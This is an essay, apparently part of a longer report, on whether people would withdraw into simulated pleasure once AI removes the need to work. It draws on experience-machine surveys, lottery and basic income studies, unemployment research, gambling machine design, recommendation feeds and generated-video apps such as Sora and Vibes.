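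Many of their reasons had little to do with reality. About a third of those who refused did not accept the terms of the thought experiment. Some doubted that the machine would work properly or that it could surprise them. Others said that they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had tried to rule that out. Nine percent thought that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a hedonistic reason to refuse. Another tenth called the machine scary or unnatural, which Weijers attributed to overactive imaginations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. Weijers concedes that people can't always tell why they made a choice, so these figures are only a rough guide to their motives.

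### Telling people they are already inside

In a 2010 paper, Felipe De Brigard asked whether people would leave an experience machine if they were already in one. *A Response to The Experience Machine*, a student essay by Ross (2022), quotes his scenario at length. A Mr Smith comes to the reader's door on a Saturday morning and explains that someone has plugged the reader's brain into an experience machine by mistake, and that everything they remember is the product of a computer program. They can go back to their real life, or stay connected and have the conversation wiped from their memory.

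De Brigard gave three versions of the story to groups of 24 students. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 percent wanted to return to reality when they heard nothing about their life there. When Mr Smith added that they were really in a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, only 13 percent wanted to go back. When he said they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50 percent did. In a follow-up reported by Ross, De Brigard told people that life outside was "not at all like" the life they knew, and 59 percent chose to stay in the machine.

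Nearly everyone should have left, even for prison, if people cared about reality above all else, and far more should have left for Monaco if they cared only about pleasure. De Brigard attributes the results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Someone with this bias would refuse either to enter the machine or to leave it.

Bias toward the status quo is well documented in other settings. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes experiments in which students were randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. Only about 10 percent swapped, though about half should have received the reward they liked less by chance. In another study, two groups of electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of each group preferred the option labelled as their current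 service, and only 6 percent wanted the one the other group had. Psychologists attribute such results partly to people weighing a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain.

De Brigard's groups were so small that the difference between 54 and 50 percent is one student. With 24 people, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. The prison result is too lopsided to be chance, but the share of all people who would leave the machine for Monaco could be half or two-thirds.

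Basil Smith, another philosopher, thought that "bias" was the wrong word, because people who leave the machine lose everyone they know, and it isn't irrational to want to keep one's friends. In 2011 he gave a similar scenario to a more varied group of people in two countries, stressing that they would have to start their lives over in reality, and 71 percent chose to stay in the machine. His result makes it less likely that De Brigard's findings were peculiar to American undergraduates, though two countries are a limited cross-cultural test. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) takes up Smith's point and suggests that people are most reluctant to lose their relationships, or at least the experience of them.

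### Removing the distortions

Weijers had tried to remove these influences in his 2012 survey. In one of his scenarios, a stranger named Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he will not remember choosing. Students had to say which would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and assuming that the machines always work. About 55 percent of 77 students chose the machine, compared with 16 percent for Nozick's scenario.

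In a set of conference slides, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 points of this 40-percentage-point shift to clearing up the story's distracting details, 12 to having students choose for a stranger rather than themselves, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality. The last change may do more than cancel status quo bias, however. The students also learn that Boris has been mostly unhappy in reality, so some may have been recommending an escape from a bad life.

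In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) asked 81 people whether a man called Boris should choose a real life or a life in the machine, and told them that he would be equally happy either way. He recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Seventy-three said Boris should choose the real life. Of the other eight, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

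Rowland gave people no option to answer that the two lives are equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this omission as a serious mistake. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 said in their explanation that it made no difference. But choosing reality in his scenario also means giving up no pleasure, so even someone who is almost sure that only pleasure matters should choose it in case they are wrong. Rowland's survey is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

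Rowland thinks many people value both reality and pleasure, but value pleasure more. This would explain why De Brigard's students chose the machine over prison but split evenly when the alternative was life in Monaco. It also fits the Boris results. If he is right, people's choice depends on how good their real lives are compared with the simulation, and a better simulation would attract more people even if nobody's values changed.

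### Pills, philosophers and absent friends

In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29 percent of people said they would enter the machine, 53 percent would take a pill that produced pleasant experiences, and 89 percent would take a pill that improved their overall functioning. The experience pill is less strange than the machine, but it also leaves people in the real world with their families, so distrust of the machine cannot account for the whole difference. The finding is still uncomfortable for anyone who relies on people's dislike of the machine, because a majority said they would accept artificial pleasure if they could stay in the real world.

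People like artificial pleasure much less as a future for everyone than as a choice for themselves. In a 2021 paper, Kelly Inglis described all of humanity plugged into a machine that gives pure pleasure without simulating a life. Only 5.3 percent of respondents thought this would be a good future to bring about. Presumably, some people who would take a pleasure pill themselves would be dismayed if everyone else did nothing but take it.

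Guido Löhr gave philosophers and other people several versions of the experience machine scenario and found that the philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent. Among those who chose reality, 46 percent of the philosophers and 39 percent of the others gave reasons that broke the scenario's rules. One philosopher could not ignore "my husband and son", and another answered that his girlfriend would be sad.

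Weijers looked at how personal relationships affect the choice in his 2018 slides, which have not been peer reviewed. He gave 140 American online workers a hypothetical, one-time offer of a permanent place in a machine, with vastly more enjoyable experiences, no health problems and improved versions of their favourite people. Forty-two percent thought it best for them to accept. He then told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68 percent accepted.

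The second figure implies that each person who enters a machine gives those outside more reason to follow, because it leaves their world a little emptier. Even in a society where most people would refuse today, many of them could enter once enough others had gone.

In Weijers's first survey, people were more likely to accept if they were interested in virtual reality or had often felt depressed in the past week. He warned that he had tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, and neither pattern showed up clearly in the second survey. Still, it would not be surprising if people with less to give up were more willing to accept.

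### From answers to behaviour

Distrust of the machine, duties to others and status quo bias distort the thought experiment as a test of hedonism, but they are also real obstacles to wireheading, so a forecast has to consider whether they would last. Distrust should fade if the machines work well for years. AI that cared for children and elderly parents would give people less reason to refuse out of duty, although it might not console a partner left behind. In a world run by powerful AI, people's actual choice could come to resemble Weijers's scenarios, which try to remove these factors and in which around half accept, more than it resembles Nozick's original.

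Smith also doubted that people filling in a questionnaire can put themselves in the position of someone really facing the decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a calm respondent is a better judge of what a good life is. That may be so, but it doesn't help predict what people would do, since those facing the real decision will not be calm respondents. A real tank could frighten or tempt them more than an imaginary one.

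A bigger difficulty is that nobody is likely to face Nozick's choice. When he returned to the subject in 1989, he specified that people had to decide whether to enter the machine for the rest of their lives. He allowed that its pleasures might be "quite acceptable in limited doses", and people can use actual products that way. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to Second Life, an online virtual world where people already find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. They can log off whenever they like, so someone who would never enter Nozick's machine for life could consistently use Second Life every evening.

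Suppose that a person who would refuse the experience machine tries ten minutes a day of simulated life and enjoys it. Each month they add another ten minutes a day. They spend two hours a day in the simulation after a year, eight hours after four years, and all sixteen of their waking hours after eight years. Each increase takes up only about 1 percent of the waking day, yet the person ends up living much as they would have in the machine.

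For that to happen, they must accept all 96 steps, each of which trades ten real minutes for ten simulated ones. A sensible person gives up the least valuable real minutes first, such as the wait for a bus. Later steps take time they value more, until they would have to give up dinner with their children and whatever else they care about most. Meanwhile the appeal of more simulated time should fall, because a twelfth hour of anything is usually less appealing than the first. The drift stops when the ten real minutes they would give up appeal to them more than the next ten simulated ones, and for most people with full lives that would probably happen long before month 96.

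A person would accept every step only if *s* stayed above *r* throughout. The simulation would have to overcome hedonic adaptation, either through constant variety or by producing wanting without liking. Real life would also have to become less appealing as it shrank, perhaps because the person's friends had withdrawn too or their own skills had lapsed. They would need an income that did not depend on work. They would also have to compare each month only with the month before, rather than with the life they had at the start.

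The philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar trap in "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (1990). A man wears a device that delivers an electric current, and each week he is offered $10,000 to turn it up by an amount too small to feel. Every increase seems worth taking, but he ends up in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to the start. Unlike Quinn's man, who cannot turn the current down, the person in the simulation can cut back in any month. They can also set a limit in advance, such as two hours a day. The limit is arbitrary, since ten more minutes would be hardly any worse, but keeping to it stops small increases from adding up.

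Even a small monthly chance of stopping makes it unlikely that someone will go the full eight years. If a person has a 5 percent chance each month of deciding to stay at their current level for good, the chance that they accept all 96 steps is 0.95⁹⁶, or about 0.7 percent. Half of such people would stop within 14 months, at no more than about two hours and twenty minutes a day. If the monthly chance is only 1 percent, 38 percent go all the way, and it takes 69 months for half to stop, by which time the simulation takes up eleven and a half hours a day. The monthly percentages are invented, but they show how much the outcome depends on a chance of stopping that is too small for a survey about the tank to measure.

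Status quo bias would at first help this person resist, because they are used to real life. After some years they would be used to the simulation, and the same bias would make it hard to leave. They would then be roughly like De Brigard's students, about half of whom said they would stay in the machine even if the alternative was being rich in Monaco. Unlike those students, they would have known all along that it was a simulation, which might make leaving easier, but the people they left eight years earlier might not be waiting for them.

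## What people do when they need not work: lotteries, basic income and unemployment

The person who adds ten minutes of simulation a month can reach sixteen hours a day only if someone else pays the bills. Most people today would have to stop long before that because they have to work. Nobody has observed a society where work is unnecessary, but economists have studied people who win money or receive regular, unconditional payments. If the need to earn money keeps people from a life of easy pleasure, these people should work much less and spend the time on entertainment. People who lose their jobs also have free time, but they did not choose it and usually have less money.

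### Lottery winners in Sweden

Rich people may have become rich because they like to work, so comparing them with poor people shows little about how money affects the wish to work. Lotteries avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the money. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, linked lottery records to official earnings data for about 200,000 Swedes aged 21 to 64. They compared only players with the same chance of a given prize, such as people who held the same number of tickets in the same draw. The prizes totaled about $650 million, and almost 1,500 were worth a million kronor (about $140,000) or more.

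Lottery winners worked slightly less. A prize of a million kronor reduced a winner's earnings by about 11,000 kronor a year, or 5.5 percent of the average, and shortened the working week by 1.3 hours. It also lowered the chance of having a job by about two percentage points. Earnings fell almost at once and stayed lower for more than ten years. Young winners cut back about as much as older ones. Winners did not change occupation more often than other players, and their income from self-employment fell, so there is little sign that they used the money to start a long-postponed project.

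But a million kronor is not enough to retire on. Spread over thirty years, it comes to about 33,000 kronor a year, a fifth of the median disposable income in Sweden in 2000. If earnings kept falling in the same proportion, a winner would need about 18 million kronor, or $2.5 million, to give up an average wage altogether. Cesarini and colleagues found no significant change in that proportion as prizes grew, but very few of their winners received that much. Americans may respond more strongly than Swedes. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues used US tax records to estimate that winners there earned about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of yearly unearned income.

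Some of the same researchers later surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players, between 5 and 22 years after a draw, for *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020). The survey letter did not mention lotteries. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and this gain showed no sign of fading with time. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller, and chance could explain them.

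The winners also spent their money slowly and still had much of it a decade later, which suggests they were not waiting for a chance to drop everything for pleasure. But neither study recorded what winners did with the extra hour or so a week, though there is weak evidence that they were more satisfied with their spare time.

### A thousand dollars a month

The largest American trial of a guaranteed income recorded how people used their time. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had often argued that some form of basic income might become necessary as AI replaced workers. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million that participants received, through a research organisation called OpenResearch.

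The trial ran in Illinois and Texas from 2020 to 2023. The researchers randomly selected 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate incomes to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month for comparison. Participants' household income averaged about $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 percent.

The current version of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) estimates that recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than the comparison group, not counting the payments. They worked one to two hours a week less, and their employment rate was 4.1 percentage points lower. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. The size of the effect on employment is uncertain. The first version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed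 income* (2024), put the fall at 2.0 points. A 2025 revision put it at 2.2 points based on participants' own answers and 6.6 points based on employers' reports to the state.

Vivalt and colleagues had participants record whole days in a phone app, in fifteen-minute steps, to find out how they used the freed hours. Leisure grew the most, followed by travel other than commuting. The researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, looking for a job or self-improvement. Time with friends, with children and alone barely changed. Neither social nor solitary leisure rose by a statistically significant amount on its own, so the diaries do not show whether recipients spent the extra leisure mostly seeing people or mostly watching television.

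Vivalt told a University of Toronto newsletter that the extra leisure "just shows what people's actual preferences are". What people choose in the moment may differ from what they would want on reflection, though in many of these cases the two probably agree. The newsletter's example is a single mother of eight who had been working two jobs and could now watch almost a whole film each week. Few people would call that wireheading. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that single parents cut their work by 2.8 hours a week, while the effect on everyone else was not statistically significant. Much of the new leisure may therefore have gone to people who had very little before.

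Some recipients may have used the time to study. *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, from the Washington think tank CBPP, argues that people in their twenties spent most of their freed hours on education. The evidence is suggestive at best, since Vivalt's team found no significant increase in the number of people who finished a degree.

Recipients did not come to think less of work either. OpenResearch asked them how much they agreed with statements about the importance of work, and their average score was 2 percent higher than the comparison group's. In interviews, people who had found jobs during the trial said they were proud of supporting themselves, and some looked down on others who would have wasted the money. The 2 percent difference is tiny, and people who had just found work had a reason to praise it. But if unearned money quickly weakened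 the wish to be useful, recipients should have scored lower than the comparison group.

The timing of the effects is consistent with a more worrying possibility, that people were slowly losing touch with work. The employment gap between recipients and the comparison group widened over the second and third years, then narrowed near the end. Recipients knew when the money would stop, and they did more to look for a job in the last year. A permanent payment would not have given them that deadline. Recipients' well-being rose in the first year and then returned to the comparison group's level, as expected from hedonic adaptation.

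In other trials, people withdrew from work even less. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. They worked slightly more than other unemployed people and reported less mental strain. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 American pilots. In the 30 randomised trials with published results on employment, the share of people in work rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), from the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such payments, also concludes that cash strengthens employment.

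These results are less relevant to a world without work than they look. Across all the pilots, payments averaged about $12,000 per recipient in total, a third of what OpenResearch paid. That much can help someone repair a car and get to work, but it can't replace a wage. Claim 3, that the need to work now holds people back, is about what happens when the wage no longer matters, and none of these trials came close to that.

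### Young men and video games

Better entertainment might draw people away from work even while they still need the money. Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Charles and Erik Hurst tested this idea in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, a 2017 working paper later published in the *Journal of Political Economy*. American men aged 21 to 30 worked 12 percent fewer hours in 2015 than in 2000, compared with 8 percent fewer for men aged 31 to 55. Over roughly the second half of that period, the time young men spent on video games and other recreational computing rose by about 50 percent.

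People who work less have more time to play, so the two trends alone do not show that games caused the fall in working hours. The economists first estimated how young men use extra free time, whatever the reason they have it, by comparing American states where leisure had grown by different amounts. They found that when total leisure rose by 1 percent, gaming and recreational computing rose by more than 2 percent. They called such an activity a "leisure luxury", by analogy with luxury goods, on which people spend a growing share of their money as they get richer.

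This let them separate cause from effect. Young men's leisure had grown by about 4 percent, which would explain perhaps a 10 percent increase in their computing time, but the actual increase was several times as large. The economists attributed the excess to better technology, then calculated how much work a man would give up if his free time became that much more enjoyable. They concluded that better games and computing had reduced young men's working hours by 1.5 to 3 percent, which is about two fifths to four fifths of the difference between the fall in their hours and the smaller fall in older men's.

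Attributing the whole excess to better technology is the weak step in this argument. The economist Gray Kimbrough argued that a change in social norms fit the data better, because gaming had become an acceptable hobby for grown men. If a man plays games after work instead of watching television, his gaming time rises without his working any less. In a review of why American employment fell after 1999, Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney gave most weight to competition from Chinese imports and to industrial robots, and judged the evidence on games too weak to estimate their effect. Employment among men in their late twenties also recovered in the later 2010s, when employers were hiring again, even though games were no worse than before.

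Even the economists' own estimate is small in absolute terms, at between half an hour and an hour of work a week. About two thirds of the young men without jobs lived with a parent or another close relative, so many of them could stop earning without going hungry. Surveys also found that young men became happier during these years, while older men with less education, who had lost work too, became less happy. If better games are part of the reason, unemployment need not feel like a disaster to someone with free housing and good games. This is closer to the worry about powerful AI than anything in the lottery studies, but it rests on a disputed estimate.

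### Marienthal

Unemployment had a very different effect in Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people that depended on one textile factory. The factory closed during 1929 and 1930, and about three quarters of the families came to rely on unemployment relief. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that studied the village from late 1931. The team weighed children's meals, read the library's records, asked people to write down what they did each hour, and secretly timed how fast villagers walked down the main street.

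The villagers had unlimited free time but did less with it than they had when they were working. Loans from the library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. Subscriptions to the serious Social Democratic newspaper fell by about 60 percent, and those to a lighter paper by 27 percent. Men walked slowly and stopped often. When they filled in their time sheets, many could remember little of the day besides getting up, eating and going to bed. One man's entry for the late morning was "in the meantime, midday comes around". The women walked faster, since they still had homes to run.

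Jahoda later argued that, besides a wage, a job gives people a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose and a position in society. In her view, the men of Marienthal had lost all of this at once.

They had also become very poor, and the study cannot fully separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income. The researchers sorted families by attitude, from "unbroken" to "apathetic", and found that mood closely tracked income. Unbroken families had an average of 34 schillings a month for each adult or the equivalent in children, while apathetic families had 19. They expected families to slide from one group to the next as their relief ran out. The study also had no similar village with a working factory for comparison.

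Whatever the cause, the villagers of Marienthal lost interest in their own projects without any pleasure to draw them away, as Butler and Lankester had feared people could. They had no television and little money for drink, so we can't tell from their case what they would have done with engineered entertainment. But people who have lost interest in this way might be especially open to whatever a machine offered them.

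### How people without jobs spend the day

In the American Time Use Survey, thousands of people each year describe everything they did the previous day. In recent years, people with jobs have watched roughly two hours of television a day, and people without jobs closer to four. People over 65, most of whom are retired, have watched more than four.

Some of the difference arises because people who watch a lot of television differ in other ways from people who don't. Aguiar, Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis tried to allow for this by comparing changes in time use between 2003 and 2010 across states where work fell by different amounts. About half of the lost working hours went to leisure, mostly sleep and television. About 30 percent went to unpaid work at home, such as cooking and repairs. Most of the rest went to things like childcare, education and health, and only a few percent went to looking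 for a job.

When work disappears, people spend a good part of the time on the easiest pleasures available. But many people without jobs are ill, and some may watch television for hours because they can't do much else. Alan Krueger found that nearly half of American men aged 25 to 54 who were neither working nor looking for work took pain medication on a given day.

Retired people come closest to meeting the condition in claim 3, since their pensions arrive whether or not they work. They watch more television than any other group, but most also keep up their friendships, and many look after grandchildren, volunteer or garden for hours at a time. This evidence is mixed, and it is hard to apply to a healthy 25-year-old because retired people are older and more often widowed or in poor health, and most have had forty years of work in which to form habits and make friends.

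### Lost income, lost standing or easy pleasure

People without work may become listless for at least three reasons: they may be short of money, they may have lost their standing and daily routine, or they may prefer easy pleasure when nothing prevents it. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues tested whether money was the main problem in a study of 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, published in 2022. They offered some refugees simple paid work, gave others the same amount of money without work, and gave a third group neither. Work improved the refugees' mental well-being much more than money alone, which made little difference. Two thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. The refugees were legally barred from most jobs and had little else to do, which may have made any work unusually welcome.

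Evidence from Germany points to social standing in particular. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they retired. Their days hardly changed and they did not become much richer, but they were no longer expected to work. In an earlier study, Knabe, Schöb and two colleagues asked employed and unemployed Germans to recount the previous day. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and enjoyed most activities less. Their days were still about as enjoyable overall, because they could do pleasant things while others were at work.

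These results suggest that unemployment makes people miserable mainly because they lose status and routine, and that poverty makes the misery worse. The evidence that people prefer easy pleasure to work is weaker. Such a preference can explain why lottery winners and OpenResearch's recipients worked modestly fewer hours, and perhaps part of the young men's gaming, but none of these groups gave up work in large numbers.

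Powerful AI would change each of these causes differently. Nobody would look down on the unemployed if nearly everyone were unemployed, so people might feel about as content as the Germans who retired. But the stigma also pushes people back to work, and they would lose that motive too. People would still have to create their own routines, which is why Bostrom puts some of his hopes in a culture that teaches people to use leisure well.

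Everyone in these studies also lived among people who still worked, which makes free time less valuable. Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim found in American survey data that unemployed people's mood improves at weekends almost as much as workers' does, largely because their friends and family are free. In a society without jobs, friends and family could be free every day. People would then have less reason to work but more reason to spend the day with one another instead of with a screen.

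The entertainment available in these studies was also far less absorbing than what powerful AI could make. A Swedish lottery winner in 1995 who cut her hours could watch television, and the recipients in Illinois and Texas had video feeds but no capable chatbots for the first two years of the trial. Their behaviour shows how much people want existing leisure once they have more money, but not how many would leave work for entertainment made to suit them personally.

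People who have lost work to AI would be the most relevant group to study. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured how they spend their days. The large time-use surveys record whether people have a job, but not whether they lost one to AI.

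## Gambling machines, video feeds and generated video

The lottery winners and the people who received $1,000 a month had only television, games and ordinary video feeds to fill their extra free time. Claim 2 is that capable AI will make entertainment that people find harder to stop using than any of these. Even without AI, the makers of gambling machines learned over decades how to keep people playing, using little more than buttons, lights and a random number generator.

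### The machine zone

Mollie, a hotel worker in Las Vegas, played video poker in two-day binges that used up whole paychecks, and she cashed in her life insurance to keep playing. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, who met her during fifteen years of research, reports in *Addiction by Design* (2012) that Mollie had long ago stopped hoping for a big win. "The thing people never understand is that I'm not playing to win," Mollie said. She played to stay in what she called the machine zone, "where nothing else matters". Schüll was surprised that most of the addicts she interviewed gave similar accounts.

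Gambling machines keep people playing largely through speed. *Digital Gambling* (Schüll, 2005) cites an industry analyst's estimate that people who pull a handle play about 300 games an hour, and that they can play twice as many with a button. Experienced players reach 900, or one every four seconds. Credits replaced coins, so players no longer stopped to insert them. One company programmed its video poker to deal faster to people who played faster, and to drop the animation for the fastest.

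The machines also pay out irregularly. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that animals respond quickly and persistently when a reward comes after an unpredictable number of attempts, since a long run of failures gives them no clear sign that the rewards have ended. Near misses and small wins similarly keep gamblers betting. On newer machines, a player can bet 45 coins across many lines and get 30 back, and the machine marks the 15-coin loss with the lights and sounds of a win.

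In the late stages of a gambling habit, winning can become a nuisance. A gambler named Sharon would rather spend two hours losing a jackpot than wait for an attendant to pay it out. Designers at one company put effort into animated bonuses, then shortened them because regular players found them an interruption. Some poker machines in Australia had an AutoPlay button that made the game run automatically. American machines had no such button, but a designer had seen players in South Carolina jam the play button down with a toothpick.

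The players do get something they value, so this is not quite what Kent Berridge calls wanting without liking. But they describe the feeling as calm or numbness, and seldom as pleasure. Sharon told Schüll that the machine was one of the few places where she was certain about anything. People may therefore settle for much less than bliss if their ordinary lives are stressful enough.

Researchers class only a few percent of Americans as pathological or problem gamblers, but *Addiction by Design* cites studies that attribute between 30 and 60 percent of gambling revenue to them. Casinos therefore have a strong financial reason to keep them playing. The book also cites a finding that regular players of video machines became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half years for other gamblers. Some of that gap may exist because people who were already close to addiction preferred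 the machines. The American Gaming Association, the industry's lobby group, goes further and says that addiction resides in people, not in machines, as Schüll (2013) reports. But casinos pay for design research because design changes how long people play.

Sharon described strapping herself into the machine and staying there until she lost. Her sessions ended when she ran out of money. In MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction* (2012), Schüll doubted proposals to slow the machines down because gamblers might just sit there longer with the same amount of money. A video feed costs nothing to watch, so money doesn't limit how long people watch it. Viewers have to stop for sleep, work or other people, and powerful AI would remove the need to work.

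### How a feed learns

A feed such as TikTok's chooses each clip by predicting what the viewer will do with it. In the simplest version, it works as follows:

1. The app records how long the viewer watches each clip, and whether they finish it, replay it or swipe it away.
2. A model represents the viewer and every clip as lists of numbers, which it has learned from the behaviour of millions of people. Viewers who linger on the same clips end up with similar lists.
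3. A quick search cuts a stock of many millions of clips to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then predicts how the viewer will respond to each one.
4. The app shows the clip with the highest score, and sometimes a less certain choice, to find out whether the viewer has tastes it has missed.
5. The system compares its prediction with what the viewer did, adjusts the numbers and chooses again.

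Google engineers described the two-stage search for YouTube in 2016, with a ranking model trained to predict watch time. In 2021 *The New York Times* published a simplified formula from an internal TikTok document. It scores a clip as

P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

where P is a predicted probability, E is an expected length of time, and each V is a weight that the company sets. If V(playtime) is large, the feed will favour whatever people watch longest.

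The formula has no term for whether the viewer is glad to have watched. Someone who stares at a clip in disgust for forty seconds produces the same watch time as someone who loves it, so a feed trained this way can learn to produce wanting without liking. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, from a European think tank, compares the result to a slot machine, because good clips turn up unpredictably among dull ones. The comparison is reasonable, although a casino sets its odds deliberately, while a feed shows dull clips mostly because its predictions were wrong.

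Ranking keeps people on a platform. Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to switch consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months, and those users spent substantially less time on the apps. In DW's *How TikTok-style videos keep human brains hooked on content* (2026), the neuroscientist Ben Rein calls personalisation the "engine" and endless scrolling only a delivery mechanism. He describes a feed as running thousands of tiny experiments on each viewer.

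### From choosing clips to making them

A recommender can only choose from what people have already made. A generative model could produce a clip for one viewer, measure their response and change the next clip, or even the rest of the same one. It could keep a joke and change the actor to test which one held the viewer's attention. Abels, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues call this kind of tailoring "hypercustomization" and treat it as a new level beyond the personalised feed (*The Governance & Behavioral Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Hypercustomization Capabilities*, 2025).

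If generated video merely added more clips of the same kind, most viewers might hardly notice, because TikTok and YouTube already have enormous stocks. Suppose that one person's enjoyment of clips follows a bell curve. The best of a million random clips would then be about 4.9 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a billion about 6.1. A stock a thousand times larger would therefore increase the best clip's margin over the average by only a quarter. People with rare tastes would gain the most.

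But a good generator would tailor its clips rather than draw them at random. If it learned which features held a particular viewer's attention, it could try combinations that no human had thought to film. One viewer supplies little data, however. Watching twenty-second clips for two hours yields 360 responses a day, and many of those depend on things unrelated to the clip, such as whether the viewer was tired or their bus arrived. The system would have to learn mostly from other people, as feeds do now, and make small adjustments for each viewer.

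Generating clips also has disadvantages compared with choosing existing ones. A clip generated for one viewer has to recover its cost in a single viewing, while millions can watch a clip that was filmed once. Ordinary clips also appeal to people partly because they are real, so a video of a man falling off a roof into a paddling pool is less funny if it was generated.

*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), a law article, argues that generative models are the next stage of the algorithms that already run search engines and social media, and that regulators should treat them together. That seems right about the companies and their incentives. But it would be wrong about the effect on viewers if tailoring video in real time worked much better than ranking existing videos, which nobody has yet tested on a large scale.

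### The "digital heroin" argument

In *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues (2025) argue that AI-generated content tailored to each viewer could become "digital heroin". They expect that models will soon generate content within seconds and adapt it as it plays. In their view, companies that earn money from engagement will train the models to maximise it, perhaps using signals as slight as a pause or the direction of the viewer's gaze. They predict that people will then use it compulsively on an unprecedented scale, with severe effects on mental health, especially among adolescents. They want governments to control it in much the same way as addictive substances.

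The technical premise is largely sound. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generated scenes at 24 frames a second that a user could walk around in, although it could keep them consistent for only a few minutes. There is much less evidence that such systems have learned what holds a particular person's attention.

The history of social media supports the premise about incentives. In *AI as Entertainment*, Kommers and Holtzman (2026) add that AI companies have to earn back enormous investments, and that entertainment markets are large enough to make up the difference if tools for work don't bring in enough. They put short-form video at about $190 billion a year and interactive media such as games at $450 billion. AI companies' revenue from business customers has grown very fast since they wrote in January 2026, so the pressure to turn to entertainment may be weaker than they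 expected.

There is no direct evidence that a better-tailored product would lead to compulsion on a new scale. Khraishi and colleagues rely on studies of social media and of dopamine. Gambling machines offer some further support, since shorter gaps between bets and rewards are associated with faster addiction. But most people who try a slot machine don't become addicted, and most soldiers who were addicted to heroin in Vietnam did not stay addicted after they came home. Comparing video to heroin also suggests physical withdrawal and fatal overdoses, which video does not cause.

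The evidence that existing video feeds cause harm is weaker than the term "brainrot" implies. Researchers at the University of Bayreuth reviewed 42 studies of short-form video with nearly 30,000 participants, most of them young. People who watched more tended to have worse attention, more anxiety and depression, and weaker self-control. The lead author, Marlene Ebster, told DW that there was still "insufficient evidence" to conclude that the platforms cause "brainrot" or extreme dopamine effects. The link with anxiety may exist because anxious people watch more videos.

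CFG replies that researchers should expect small average effects when they combine every kind of user and content into a single measure of screen time, even if some users suffer serious harm. It also points out that the platforms hold the detailed data that could settle the matter. This is a good reason not to take small averages as proof of safety, but it is not evidence that the hidden harms are large or that most people will succumb.

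### What happened to Sora and Vibes

Two companies tested the demand for generated video in the autumn of 2025. Meta opened Vibes, a feed of AI-made clips, inside its Meta AI app in September. Within days, OpenAI released Sora, an app where people could generate short videos from typed descriptions and scroll through other people's. Users could also put their own faces into the clips, or the faces of friends who agreed.

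Sora passed a million downloads in less than five days, even though it was available only by invitation in the United States and Canada. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that downloads later fell by 32 percent in December and another 45 percent in January, to about 1.2 million. Olivia Moore, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, shared an estimate that only about 1 percent of new users were still opening the app after thirty days, compared with roughly a third for TikTok. OpenAI had not published the Sora figure, so it deserves some caution.

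In December 2025 Disney agreed to license its characters, including Mickey Mouse and Yoda, for use in Sora. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut the app down. Press reports cited the computing power it used and its shrinking audience.

Vibes is harder to judge. The traffic-analysis firm Similarweb estimated that the Meta AI app had about 775,000 daily users before Vibes launched and 2.7 million four weeks later. Some of the new users may have come because they couldn't get an invitation to Sora. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October that retention looked good, but gave no number. Meta began testing Vibes as a separate app in early 2026.

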